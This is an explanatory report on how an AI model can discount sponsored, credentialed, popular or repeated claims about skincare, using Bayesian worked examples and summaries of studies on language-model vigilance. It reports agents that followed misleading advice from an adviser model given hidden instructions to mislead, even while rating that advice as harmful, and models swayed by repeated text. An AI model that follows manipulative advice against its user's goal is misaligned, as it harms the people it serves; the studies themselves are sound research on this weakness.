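A better way to measure hidden payment is to start with posts that were paid for and count how many disclose it. Dupuis and colleagues cite a study of celebrities' Instagram posts in which fewer than 5% of the posts sponsored by food companies carried a hashtag or similar term identifying them as sponsored. Another approach is to offer influencers money and see whether they agree to hide it. In a sting described in NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), 35% of TikTok influencers agreed to promote candidates in the US midterm elections without disclosing payment. The sting involved political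 posts rather than serum reviews, but the result suggests that undisclosed deals are not hard to arrange.

### What a missing label is worth

Nobody knows what share of posts about collagen are paid, so the numbers here are assumptions. If 40 of 100 posts are paid, 30% of the paid posts are labelled as paid, and no unpaid posts are, then 12 posts are labelled and 88 are not. Of those 88, 28 are paid, so the probability that an unlabelled post is paid is about 32%.

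Before looking for a label, the assistant should have put that probability at 40%. Finding none lowers it by only eight percentage points.

In general, if *p* is the share of posts that are paid and *d* is the share of paid posts that disclose it, the probability that an unlabelled post is paid is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*). Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Paid posts that disclose | If 40% of all posts are paid | If 70% of all posts are paid |
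|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 69% |
| 30% | 32% | 62% |
| 90% | 6% | 19% |

A missing label is weak evidence of independence unless nearly everyone who takes money discloses it. For an assistant, *d* should be the share of paid posts whose label reaches the assistant. This will be lower than the share whose label viewers see, because retrieval can drop labels.

Other signs of payment are often easier to find. In *Beef Tallow‐Based Skincare Claims in Social Media*, Almatroud, Choi and colleagues (2025) examined 200 posts about rendered beef fat as a skincare product, 50 each from YouTube Shorts, ordinary YouTube videos, Instagram and TikTok. They looked for affiliate links, discount codes and stated ownership or employment as well as sponsorship. They give no sponsorship figure for TikTok, but of the other 150 posts, 37 were sponsored and 111 had some commercial tie. Many of those 111 were brands'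 own posts, especially on Instagram. An assistant that checked only for sponsorship would have missed about two-thirds of the ties.

The assistant can also look for financial ties outside the post. The creator's profile may link to a shop, the brand's website may list her as an ambassador or medical adviser, and a researcher's journal articles usually include a statement of competing interests. In the United States, the government's Open Payments database records what drug and device makers pay physicians, but a firm that sells only cosmetics or supplements does not have to report to it, so a dermatologist with no payments listed there may still be paid by a company that sells face cream.

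### Why the assistant shouldn't presume payment

In the worked example, 60 of the 88 unlabelled posts are unpaid. An assistant that treated every enthusiastic post as an advertisement would be wrong about all 60, and would imply that the people who wrote them had broken disclosure rules. Unpaid enthusiasts would suffer most, since they have no label to show and no easy way to prove that nobody paid them.

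Lawsuits and general suspicion don't show whether a particular influencer was paid, either. Law360's *Gymshark's Paid Influencer 'Army' Hides Ad Deals, Says Suit* reports on a proposed class action that accuses the sportswear company Gymshark of paying an "army" of influencers who hide their deals. This allegation about the company's practice gives an assistant a reason to look for discount codes in posts about Gymshark leggings, but no grounds for telling a user that a particular woman wearing them was paid.

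An assistant can use an estimate such as 32% to decide how much weight to give unlabelled posts as a group, but it needs evidence about a named person before accusing them. Without that evidence, it should record the person's payment status as "unknown" rather than "paid" or "independent".

### How much a credential helps

Three recent studies of skincare content show what a relevant qualification adds. All three are small.

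In *Omission of Risk in Vitamin A–Related Dermatologic Instagram Posts*, Vanaria, Povelaitis and colleagues (2025) examined the 30 most-viewed Instagram videos about retinoids, vitamin A compounds that people use to treat acne and wrinkles. Dermatologists made 10 of the videos, other physicians made 3, and laypeople made 17. Four reviewers with dermatology training scored each video with DISCERN, a standard questionnaire for rating health information. Dermatologists' videos scored higher than laypeople's, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The other physicians' videos scored no better than laypeople's, but three videos are too few to show much.

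All the groups tended to leave out the risks, even though retinoids commonly cause irritation and dryness and make skin more sensitive to light. The reviewers ignored captions and on-screen text, so they may have missed warnings that some creators put there. DISCERN rates how complete and balanced information is more than whether each sentence is true, so the study is better evidence of omissions than of errors.

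In the tallow study, 7% of dermatologists' posts recommended tallow for the skin, compared with 55% for other physicians and 83% for everyone else. Commercial ties were present in 7%, 67% and 76% of posts, respectively. The sample included only 15 posts by dermatologists and 9 by other physicians. The study counted only ties to the products in the post, so a dermatologist who criticised tallow while advising a rival moisturiser brand could have passed as unbiased. The researchers found no high-level evidence that tallow helps with acne, eczema or psoriasis, and some of its fatty acids might make acne worse.

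Only 31 of the 200 tallow posts mentioned any risk, and about half of those came from dermatologists. That would be nearly all the dermatologists in the sample. In the retinoid study, by contrast, dermatologists often said nothing about risks. Perhaps experts mention risks when warning people off a product and forget them when recommending one. If so, an assistant that finds a dermatologist's video recommending retinol should look up the side effects separately.

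The third study included no videos by dermatologists, so it cannot compare them with other creators. In May 2026 researchers searched TikTok for Korean skincare and "glass skin", a very smooth and shiny look, using a new account to limit personalisation. Tech Times UK's *Nearly 95% of 'Glass Skin' TikToks Make Misleading Claims* (2026) reports that 36 of the 38 videos they assessed contained at least one potentially misleading claim. One video mentioned irritation, two mentioned sun protection, and 45% promoted excessive combinations of active ingredients without appropriate safety guidance.

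TikTok objected that nobody should draw conclusions from 38 videos on a platform with more than 100 million new posts a day. How the researchers chose the videos matters more than the size of the platform. They screened the top results for five search terms, so their findings describe roughly what somebody searching for those terms would have seen, not TikTok as a whole.

### Credentials that don't fit or aren't real

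The FTC requires an expert's qualifications to fit the product she recommends. A car advertisement is deceptive if it quotes an "engineer" whose field is chemical engineering, and an advertisement in which a "doctor" recommends a hearing aid implies that the doctor knows about hearing. In their review of prescription drug promotion, Gell and colleagues found that influencers often spoke beyond their clinical expertise. But the review also describes a study of Japanese physicians' posts about COVID-19 drugs that found most of the content accurate.

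Even an expert in the relevant field can be wrong if a company shows her only some of the evidence. In another of the FTC's examples, a dermatologist paid by a drug company asks for the evidence behind an acne treatment and receives a study with no apparent flaws. The company withholds a larger, better-controlled study that found no significant improvement. Her statement that the treatment is "clinically proven" is deceptive. The company is liable for it, but she is not, because she had no reason to know it was deceptive. An assistant could verify her qualifications and honesty and still pass on a false claim.

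Some credentials are invented. The FTC describes a trampoline manufacturer that runs a review site under the name of an independent trampoline institute, and supplement sellers can set up an "institute" just as easily. An assistant should find out who owns such a body and whether it tests anything. It can check an individual's name and specialty against a medical register. It should also be careful with job titles, because some require no qualification. In the United Kingdom, for example, the law reserves "dietitian" for registered professionals, but anyone may work as a "nutritionist".

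Sometimes these checks fail because a creator uses only a first name or practises in a country whose register is not online. Vanaria and colleagues excluded videos when they could not verify the creator's qualifications. An assistant can instead treat the qualification as unconfirmed and judge the post as it would a layperson's, without suggesting that the creator lied.

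## Discounting a recommendation for the speaker's interest

After working out who is speaking and who may have paid them, an assistant still has to decide how much their recommendation counts. Suppose it gives a face serum a 0.5 probability of working. A reviewer recommends 90% of the serums that work. She also recommends some useless ones, 30% of them if nobody pays her and 80% if the maker does. Once she recommends this serum, the probability that it works is:

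- unpaid: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75
- paid: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.53

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The top of each fraction is the probability that the serum works and she recommends it, and the bottom is the probability that she recommends it. She is three times as likely to recommend a working serum as a useless one when she isn't paid, but only about 1.1 times as likely when she is, so her paid recommendation is almost no evidence that the serum works.

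The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%. Many creators say they accept deals only for products they already like. If this selectivity lowers the rate for useless serums to 50%, belief rises to 0.64. An assistant can't observe this rate, but it can check whether the creator has ever criticised a sponsor's product, or has called several different serums her favourite within a few months.

Often the assistant won't know whether anyone paid her. If it puts the chance that she was paid at 32%, the figure for unlabelled posts in the earlier worked example, the rate at which she recommends useless serums becomes a weighted average, 0.32 × 80% + 0.68 × 30%, or about 46%. Her recommendation then raises the assistant's belief that the serum works to 0.66.

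### Deriving the discount from motives

Motivational vigilance means adjusting belief in a statement for the speaker's intentions and incentives. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, work out how often a speaker would recommend good and bad products from what she wants, instead of assuming the rates. Their model starts with how much the speaker values each thing the listener might do:

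*J*(*a*) = λ*L*(*a*) + (1 − λ)*S*(*a*)

Here *a* is an action, such as buying the serum. *L*(*a*) is the listener's reward if he takes that action, *S*(*a*) is the speaker's reward, and *J*(*a*) is the joint reward the speaker cares about. λ (lambda) is her benevolence, from 0 if she considers only her own reward to 1 if she considers only the listener's.

She then chooses what to say:

*P*(*u*) ∝ exp[β × Σ *J*(*a*) × π(*a* | *u*)]

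*P*(*u*) is the probability that she makes the statement *u*, and π(*a* | *u*) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes her at her word, responds with action *a*. The sign Σ means adding up over *A*, the set of available actions, so the sum is the joint reward she can expect from making the statement. β (beta) measures how reliably she picks the statement that serves her best, and exp is the exponential function. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total for all possible statements gives probabilities that add up to 1.

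A vigilant listener reasons backwards from what she said to how good the product is:

*P*(*L* | *u*) ∝ *P*(*u* | *S*, *L*, λ, *A*) × *P*(*S*) × *P*(*L*) × *P*(λ)

The left side is the listener's belief about his own reward after hearing the speaker. The right side is the probability that she would say what she said, given both their rewards, her benevolence and the available actions, multiplied by his earlier beliefs about her reward, his reward and her benevolence. If he is unsure of her reward or her benevolence, he adds up the results over the possible values.

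Some invented numbers show how it works. A working serum is worth 1 to the buyer, a useless one is worth 0, and keeping his money is worth 0.5. A sale is worth 1 to a creator on commission. Buyers do as she tells them, and β is 4. If her benevolence is 0.2 and the serum is useless, recommending it is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to her, and telling people to skip it is worth 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1. She therefore recommends it 94% of the time. She would recommend a working serum 97% of the time, so her advice moves a vigilant buyer only from 0.5 to 0.51. The same calculation for other creators gives:

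| Creator | Belief after her recommendation, no commission | Belief after her recommendation, with commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly self-interested (λ = 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mostly benevolent (λ = 0.9) | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The commission reduces the self-interested creator's credibility by more than twice as much as the benevolent creator's. The self-interested creator's recommendation is weak evidence even without a commission, because she has little reason to care what buyers choose.

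Oktar and colleagues call the effect of the commission "explaining away" and compare it to a wet window. Rain would explain the water, but learning that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely, even if somebody switches the sprinkler on at random. A commission similarly explains the praise, so the listener has less reason to think the serum is good.

People reason in roughly this way. In a larger study by the same three researchers, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), 626 American adults judged a credit card, a house or a drug recommended by people ranging from strangers to partners and mothers, with four sizes of incentive. Across the 16 combinations, the model's average predictions correlated with people's average answers at 0.94 to 0.99. But a much simpler rule, subtracting the speaker's incentive from her benevolence, explained as much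 of the variation in individual answers, about 32%.

A second experiment, with 555 adults, distinguished the rational model from the crude rule by giving the speaker and the listener a shared interest. For example, the card company split the referral bonus between them. Larger incentives now made people trust the recommendation more, as only the rational model predicts.

An assistant that trusts a recommendation less whenever the speaker stands to make money is using too crude a rule, because some financial interests reward good advice. A trainer who is paid only if her client reaches an agreed strength target has a financial interest in advising the client well. A discount code for a serum, by contrast, shares some of the money with the buyer through a lower price, but it doesn't make the serum any more likely to work.

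### Testing language models for vigilance

*Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, October 2025) tested whether language models adjust for a speaker's motives. Its three experiments ranged from a simple game to real advertisements.

In the game, one player looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated the difference between the number of blue and the number of yellow. A second player saw harder pictures with the same answers, made a guess, and then learned a number from the first player. This was either advice, which could be dishonest, or the first player's actual answer, which the second player had "spied". The same model, either GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, played both parts. Like people, both models moved their guesses further towards spied answers than towards advice, and further when the players shared the reward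 than when they competed.

Asking the models to reason step by step made them easier to influence. In three of four cases, they then moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved about a third of the way.

The vignette experiment used the same credit card, house and drug stories as the human studies. In the drug story, a doctor prescribes a drug after receiving between $0 and $10,000 from its maker. The doctor is a stranger found online, a recommended doctor, a friend or the patient's mother. The researchers asked each language model how good the drug was likely to be. In separate conversations, they asked how much the doctor cared about the patient and how much the payment would matter to the doctor. They entered these last two ratings into the rational model and checked whether its predictions matched the language model's ratings of the drug.

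For the sponsorship experiment, the researchers drew 300 segments at random from the SponsorBlock database, advertising products ranging from NordVPN to the nutrition supplement AG1. Each model received the video's title, the channel's name and description, and the transcript of the advertisement with brand names removed. It then rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. In a second round, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives.

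The table gives the correlation between each model's ratings of the product and the rational model's predictions. Ranges cover four ways of asking.

| Model | Vignettes (average) | Sponsor segments | Sponsor segments, told to consider motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | −0.006 to 0.121 | 0.137 to 0.312 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.876 | −0.011 to 0.098 | 0.029 to 0.152 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.845 | 0.033 to 0.190 | 0.200 to 0.283 |
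| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.788 | not tested | not tested |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 0.716 | not tested | not tested |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.705 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 0.326 | not tested | not tested |

The reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did worse on the vignettes than the four large models that answer directly. DeepSeek-R1's average combines two very different scores, 0.793 when the story addressed the model as the patient and −0.141 when a user described the same situation and asked for the model's opinion. An assistant answering the collagen question is in the second role.

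All the models that read sponsor segments did far worse on them than on the vignettes. Transcript length seems to be part of the reason. In one condition, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.386 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and about zero for the longest quarter.

### What these correlations measure

The rational model calculated its predictions from each language model's own ratings of trust and incentives. A high correlation therefore shows that a language model was consistent, in that it gave lower ratings to products recommended by speakers it had rated as selfish and well paid, but its ratings of the speakers could still be wrong. A language model that overrated the trustworthiness of every doctor with a skincare brand could still score 0.9 by rating their recommendations highly too. Adding 20 points to every product's rating would also leave the correlation unchanged.

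A low correlation doesn't show that the models believed the advertisements, because a model that rated every product as poor would also score near zero. Wu and colleagues raise the possibility that the product ratings depended on something the rational model leaves out, such as how much the creator seemed to know.

The two experiments also differed in ways that probably widened the gap. The vignette experiment varied the payment from nothing to a very large sum and presented all 16 combinations in one conversation, which makes the contrast hard to miss. In the sponsor experiment, every speaker had a deal and the models saw each segment in a separate conversation. Incentives that hardly vary can't explain much of the variation in the ratings, however vigilant the model is. The sponsor experiment also had no human participants for comparison and no measure of product quality.

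The improvement after the extra sentence is more informative, because the segments stayed the same. It suggests that the models could take motives into account but often didn't unless told to. Even so, the best result was 0.312, which leaves about 90% of the variation unexplained.

### Agents that follow advice they rate as harmful

All these models are old, and nobody seems to have repeated the sponsor experiment in print on models from 2026. The closest later work concerns agents, which are models that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. In *Under the Influence* (October 2026), Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had to find a safe download among websites carrying viruses, pick the best deal from second-hand listings that included a scam, or choose the right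 fix for insecure code. At each step they received advice from GPT-5, which had hidden instructions either to help or to mislead them.

On average, the agents solved about 71% of tasks without advice, 91% with helpful advice and 31% with misleading advice. In the shopping task, the one most like buying a serum, misleading advice lowered their success rate by 46 percentage points.

The researchers then asked the agents to rate the advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The average was −0.47 for misleading advice and 0.54 for helpful advice. The agents could tell the two apart when asked, but still often followed the misleading advice. Robinson and colleagues attribute this to naive trust, and suggest it may come from training models to satisfy the people they talk to.

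They tried two remedies. One was a warning in the agent's instructions that the advice could be helpful or manipulative. The other, which they call a vigilance harness, puts three questions to the model separately: what the adviser wants it to do, how good that action would be, and what it would do without advice. The model answers the last two without seeing the adviser's wording, so a persuasive pitch can't influence them. Combining the reported averages gives approximate success rates:

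| | Helpful advice | Misleading advice |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 91% | 31% |
| Warning | 76% | 49% |
| Harness | 74% | 67% |

Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. The harness therefore mostly restored what they could do alone, and it lost nearly all the benefit of a good adviser. These averages don't support the paper's claim that the harness retains that benefit.

The formula may explain this. The harness keeps an estimate of the adviser's usefulness, which starts at 0.5, and follows her advice instead of the agent's own choice only if the estimate exceeds the agent's usual success rate, about 0.7. One piece of helpful advice with the average rating of 0.54 raises the estimate only to about 0.57. The agent makes only one decision in the shopping task, so an honest adviser rarely has a chance to earn enough trust.

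The warning improved results by 18 points when the advice was misleading but worsened them by 16 points when it was helpful. This looks largely like the blanket scepticism described earlier, in which people lower their trust in sound and unsound claims alike.

These agents faced an adviser who knew the right answer and was trying to harm them, and each task type had only four to ten examples. A paid creator usually wants to sell something, not to cause harm, and some of what she sells works. Still, an assistant could borrow part of the design. Before reading the sponsored transcript, it could estimate from the evidence alone whether collagen firms the skin, and then decide how far the transcript should change that estimate.

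### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its speaker?

Logic textbooks warn against rejecting a claim because of who made it. Paying a creator to recommend a serum doesn't change whether the serum works. On this view, an assistant should ignore the speaker and assess only the claim.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, replies by separating verification from testimony. A listener who can check the reasoning himself, as with a mathematical proof, should ignore who the speaker is. Otherwise he is relying on the speaker's word, and how much he should trust it depends on what she knows and what she wants.

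Many statements about skincare mix claims an assistant can check with claims it has to take on trust. A brand's chemist might argue that collagen molecules in a cream are too large to get through the skin, and add that her company's unpublished trial found that its powder reduced wrinkles. An assistant can look up the size of the molecules regardless of who employs her, but her employer matters when it has to take her word for the trial. If the company publishes the full trial, the assistant can assess the method and should rely much less on its opinion of her, although the company may still have chosen which trial to publish.

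Counting her interest as evidence against the product would be a fallacy. In the opening example, the paid recommendation raised belief from 0.5 to 0.53. An assistant that instead lowered its belief to 0.3 only because the maker paid for praise would be mistaken. People sometimes do count a recommendation against a product. In the experiment by Oktar and colleagues, participants rated the credit card as worse than neutral when a stranger recommended it.

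A surprisingly weak statement in favour of a claim can be a reason to believe the claim less. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts this only when listeners expect the speaker to be trying to persuade them and to choose the strongest evidence available. Suppose a large brand has sold a serum for ten years and its advertisement claims only that "skin feels softer". If the brand had a good trial showing fewer wrinkles, it would presumably have mentioned it, so the advertisement is some evidence that no such trial exists. The same words from a forum user would be mildly favourable, because she had no trial to report.

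Language models don't keep these judgements separate very well. Loi had five chat models and one evaluation model rate short political arguments attributed to different organisations, and collected 2,976 usable ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-6 Sol rated an argument based on national security 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans, a student group, and 0.36 when the same text was attributed to the anti-war organisation CODEPINK. For an argument based on civil rights, the two scores were almost equal. Some of the written explanations included doubts that the organisation would make such an argument, and those doubts seem to have lowered the score for the argument itself.

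Loi recommends assessing three things separately: how good the argument is, how credible the speaker is on the subject, and whether the speaker really said it. If an assistant finds a post in which a famous dermatologist praises beef tallow, it may well doubt that the post is genuine. It should then check her account, and not judge the argument for tallow to be weaker because she may not have written the post.

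### When the paid speaker knows most

Suppose a formulation chemist, paid by the maker, recommends 95% of working serums and 50% of useless ones. An unpaid enthusiast can hardly tell them apart and recommends 60% and 50%. If a serum has a 50% chance of working before anyone recommends it, the chemist's recommendation raises that chance to 66% and the enthusiast's raises it to 55%, so the chemist is the better source despite her salary. If her employer pushed her to recommend 90% of the useless serums, her recommendation would raise the chance to only 51%, and the enthusiast would be the better source.

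The economic model of "cheap talk" describes what a biased expert can still communicate when they can say anything without penalty but can't prove it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses a version by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel to test the honesty of language models, and calculates the results for several amounts of bias. If the expert were recommending a serum, the model would represent the serum's true quality as a number between 0 and 1, and the expert would want buyers to act as if that number were higher by a fixed amount.

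| How much better the expert wants it to seem | How many distinct messages buyers can believe |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unlimited: she can report the exact quality |
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |

At a bias of 0.12, buyers can learn only whether the quality is below or above 0.26. If the chemist calls the serum "outstanding", they should conclude only that it isn't terrible and estimate its quality at about 0.63, the middle of the upper range. Finer distinctions, such as between "good" and "outstanding", carry no information because she would always choose the better word. This limit doesn't apply to claims she can prove, for example with a laboratory report that buyers can check.

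An assistant can use a paid expert's broad judgement and ignore her superlatives. It can also rely on her more for some facts than for others. A chemist who sells a vitamin C serum has little reason to mislead anyone about how to store it, but a strong reason to exaggerate how much better it is than a cheaper one.

Knowledge also makes it easier to mislead people without lying. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not. An assistant that only checked whether each of her sentences was true could still be misled. It should also ask what someone in her position would know but hasn't said, such as how many people were in the trial and what happened to the rest.

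### Statements against the speaker's own interest

A dermatologist who sells a collagen powder tells her followers that it won't help their acne and that sunscreen would do more for their skin. She loses sales by saying so, which makes it easier to believe she means it.

Bayes' rule supports this. In the opening example, payment changed only how often the reviewer recommended useless serums, but it would probably also make her recommend more of the working ones, say 99% instead of 90%. An unpaid reviewer then warns people against 10% of working serums and 70% of useless ones, so her warning lowers belief that a serum works from 0.5 to about 0.13. A paid reviewer warns against only 1% of working serums and 20% of useless ones, so her warning is stronger evidence and lowers belief to about 0.05, even though her praise is nearly worthless as evidence.

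Loi gives such statements extra weight only if the speaker really made them, they really harm her interests, and the listener knows enough about her situation to judge the harm. A fabricated screenshot of a brand's founder admitting that her serum is useless fails the first condition. A creator who tells people to stop buying collagen, and then recommends a vitamin C powder from her own shop, fails the second because she loses nothing. The assistant would need to find the shop to notice this.

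Small admissions need particular care because they are also a sales technique. Loi cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who advises persuaders to admit a weakness before presenting their strengths, since audiences may take the admission as a sign of honesty. "It smells a bit odd, but my skin has never looked better" probably loses the creator very few sales. The assistant can treat the remark as good evidence about the smell, but it should not trust her claims about wrinkles more because of it.

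In an exploratory audit that Loi ran in December 2025 and January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 reacted in opposite ways to unexpected statements. It rated an argument for reforming Germany's limit on public borrowing at 0.65 when no source was named, but at 0.75 when the argument came from Christian Lindner, a politician known for opposing debt. It explained that his change of position made the argument more credible. In another conversation, it lowered its score for an argument for keeping the limit from 0.65 to 0.60 when the source was a leader of the Social Democrats, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. The later test of 2,976 ratings had no scores for unattributed arguments, so it couldn't show whether newer models raise or lower their scores for statements against interest.

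## Telling popularity and repetition from independent support

A search about collagen usually returns many people who agree, so the assistant also has to decide how much their agreement adds to the evidence. In the earlier serum example, one unpaid reviewer's recommendation raised the probability that the serum works from 0.5 to 0.75. If a second, equally reliable reviewer tries the serum separately and also recommends it, the probability rises to 0.90, and a third such reviewer raises it to 0.96. If the second and third reviewers only repeated the first review, the probability stays at 0.75.

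Most real cases fall somewhere in between. Ten creators who promote a collagen powder may each have tried it, but the same brand told all of them what to expect. Statisticians describe this with an effective number of independent voices:

*n*(effective) = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of speakers, and *r* is the correlation between any two speakers' errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. If the ten creators' errors correlate at 0.8 because they share a brief, they count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent speakers.

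The formula comes from averaging. Suppose each speaker estimates how much the powder firms the skin, and all the estimates have the same variance, σ² (the average squared error). The average of *n* such estimates has variance (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). The average of *m* unrelated estimates has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number.

| Correlation between errors | 10 speakers | 100 speakers | Most voices any number of speakers can provide |
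|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The limit is 1/*r*, so a brand that hires 90 more creators on the same brief adds almost no independent support. The 1.2 voices are also still paid, and the assistant has to discount them for that separately.

The formula assumes that every pair of speakers has the same correlation, which is rarely true. Suppose an eleventh reviewer has no connection to the brand. A plain average of all eleven is worth only about 1.5 independent voices, because the ten creators outweigh her. If the assistant treats the ten as one group and weighs that group against her, the result is worth about 2.2. The assistant should therefore group speakers by origin before counting them.

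### Finding the shared origin

An assistant can't observe *r*, but it can look for signs that several claims share a source. Two creators may use the same odd phrase, cite the same eight-week figure, offer codes for the same brand, or post within a few days of each other.

People can make similar statements without copying each other, because accurate reports agree. Forty users who report that a sunscreen leaves a white cast may each have seen it. Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying, which is why a teacher suspects it when two pupils give the same wrong answer. If five reviews of a collagen powder all misstate the dose in the same way, at least four of the reviewers probably didn't read the label.

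Unpaid speakers can also rely on the same source. If six enthusiasts all cite one small trial, they provide only that trial's evidence on whether collagen firms the skin, though they may still be six independent sources on how the powder tastes. The assistant therefore has to count independent sources separately for each claim.

### What popularity can show

Popularity is good evidence when many people can judge the matter for themselves, do so separately, and are about as likely to report a bad result as a good one.

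| Question | What many users' reports add |
|---|---|
| Does the cream feel greasy or pill under make-up? | A lot, because anyone can tell within days |
| Does it sting, or does the powder upset the stomach? | A lot for common reactions, little for rare or delayed ones |
| Is the price normal? | A lot, because buyers and shops reveal the going rate |
| What tends to go wrong? | A lot, if separate buyers keep reporting the same broken pump or clumping powder |
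| Does it reduce wrinkles? | Little, because users can't separate the product from everything else that changed |
| Does the tub contain what the label promises? | Almost nothing, because only a laboratory can tell |

Having many reviewers is especially useful for detecting side effects. If a cream gives 1 user in 500 a rash, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 2,000 users gets it, but only a 2% chance that at least one of ten creators does. A large set of reviews can therefore include a warning that is missing from every sponsored video.

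The assistant should compare complaint rates, not totals. A moisturiser with 300 complaints of stinging in 30,000 reviews has a rate of 1%, while one with 40 complaints in 500 reviews has a rate of 8%. These rates are uncertain, because people whose skin stings may be more likely to write a review than people who noticed nothing. If this affects both products equally, the comparison still works.

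Follower and view counts are much weaker evidence. A view count records how many times people started a video, often because the platform recommended it or the brand paid to promote it. People may follow a creator because they like her jokes or her kitchen. A large audience gives critics more chances to catch a mistake, which counts slightly in a popular creator's favour. But brands pay more for large audiences, and anyone can buy fake followers. A large following doesn't show expertise either, since few of the popular influencers in Stocking and colleagues' study worked in conventional medicine.

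### Do models respond to reliability or to popularity?

Source discernment means changing an estimate more in response to a reliable source than to an unreliable one. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) measured it with Learn2Discern, a benchmark published in July. The study ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

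In each trial, a model estimated a number, such as the share of Americans in 1973 who thought of God as a judge. The researchers then told it that a named news site gave a particular answer, and asked what it thought now. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites varied in reliability, measured by a composite of expert ratings, and in popularity, measured by a score based on links from other sites.

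Source discernment was the rank correlation between how far the model moved and how reliable the site was. A model that always moved further for more reliable sites would score 1, and one that ignored reliability would score about 0. Overall, the correlation of movement with reliability was 0.03, and with popularity it was 0.07.

Popularity therefore mattered about twice as much as reliability, but both effects are tiny. Even 0.07 accounts for about half a percent of the variation in ranks, so the models barely distinguished between the sites by either measure. The result may not apply to skincare creators, because all the sites were news sites and the popularity score doesn't measure followers.

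The researchers measured movement as the raw change in the answer, which probably lowers the correlation because a question about a country's income allows far larger changes than one about a percentage. They avoided this problem by also comparing pairs of trials on the same question with the same error. The models moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of these pairs, compared with 50% by chance. But this measure counts ties as half, and the models didn't move at all in about 48% of trials, so it may also understate the models' discernment.

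A model could fail because it misjudges which sites are reliable, or because it judges them well but doesn't use the judgement. To separate the two, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate the site from 0 to 1 before answering again. The ratings correlated with expert ratings at 0.41, so the models knew something about the sites but misjudged many. How far the models moved their answers correlated with their own ratings at 0.46, so they often failed to apply those ratings. The 0.46 may overstate how much they used the ratings, because they rated each site after seeing its claim. An implausible claim could have both lowered the rating and kept the model from moving its answer.

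Several prompts helped with part of the problem:

- Asking for a reliability rating, with an instruction to move further for reliable sites, improved source discernment, but only to 0.089.
- Asking models to treat the task as Bayesian updating also improved it, but they moved too much overall and gave up more correct answers.
- Asking them to check first whether their original answer was correct helped them keep correct answers.
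- Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved how well they told accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

Newer and larger models were better at resisting false claims. When GPT-5 had been right and the site was wrong, it kept its answer 92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. But its source discernment was 0.032, close to GPT-3.5-Turbo's 0.026. Making models more capable seems to have improved their knowledge of facts more than their use of sources.

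### Repetition can outweigh a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, January 2026) reported much larger effects of source type. The researchers tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, product or place that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. One table might be attributed to an invented civil registry and the other to an invented social media user. The model had to choose between the two versions of the detail, and the researchers measured how much the source labels changed its probability of choosing each.

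The models generally favoured government sources over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 tended to favour social media users with more followers and newspapers with higher circulations. When the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article number, the preference disappeared, so the models weren't just choosing the larger number. But the low-follower accounts had fewer than 100 followers, so the test can't show whether a model trusts a creator with two million followers more than one with 200,000.

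Academic titles had only a weak effect. This may be sensible, since a "Dr." before a name doesn't show what the person is a doctor of. But a model that gives more weight to a large audience than to a qualification could easily rank a popular creator above a dermatologist.

The researchers then had a social media user contradict a government source and repeated the user's table in different ways. The figures show how far this moved the models towards the user's answer, on average:

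| What the model saw | Shift towards the social media answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The same user's table twice | 30.0 |
| The table twice, under two different users | 33.9 |
| The table once, with two users named above it | 6.2 |

A second copy of the table from the same user adds no evidence, yet it was enough to reverse the models' preference for the government source. A second user might add some evidence, but had little effect unless the table was also repeated. The models were mostly responding to repeated text. An assistant with this weakness could prefer a brand's claim about collagen just because three search results contained the same press release.

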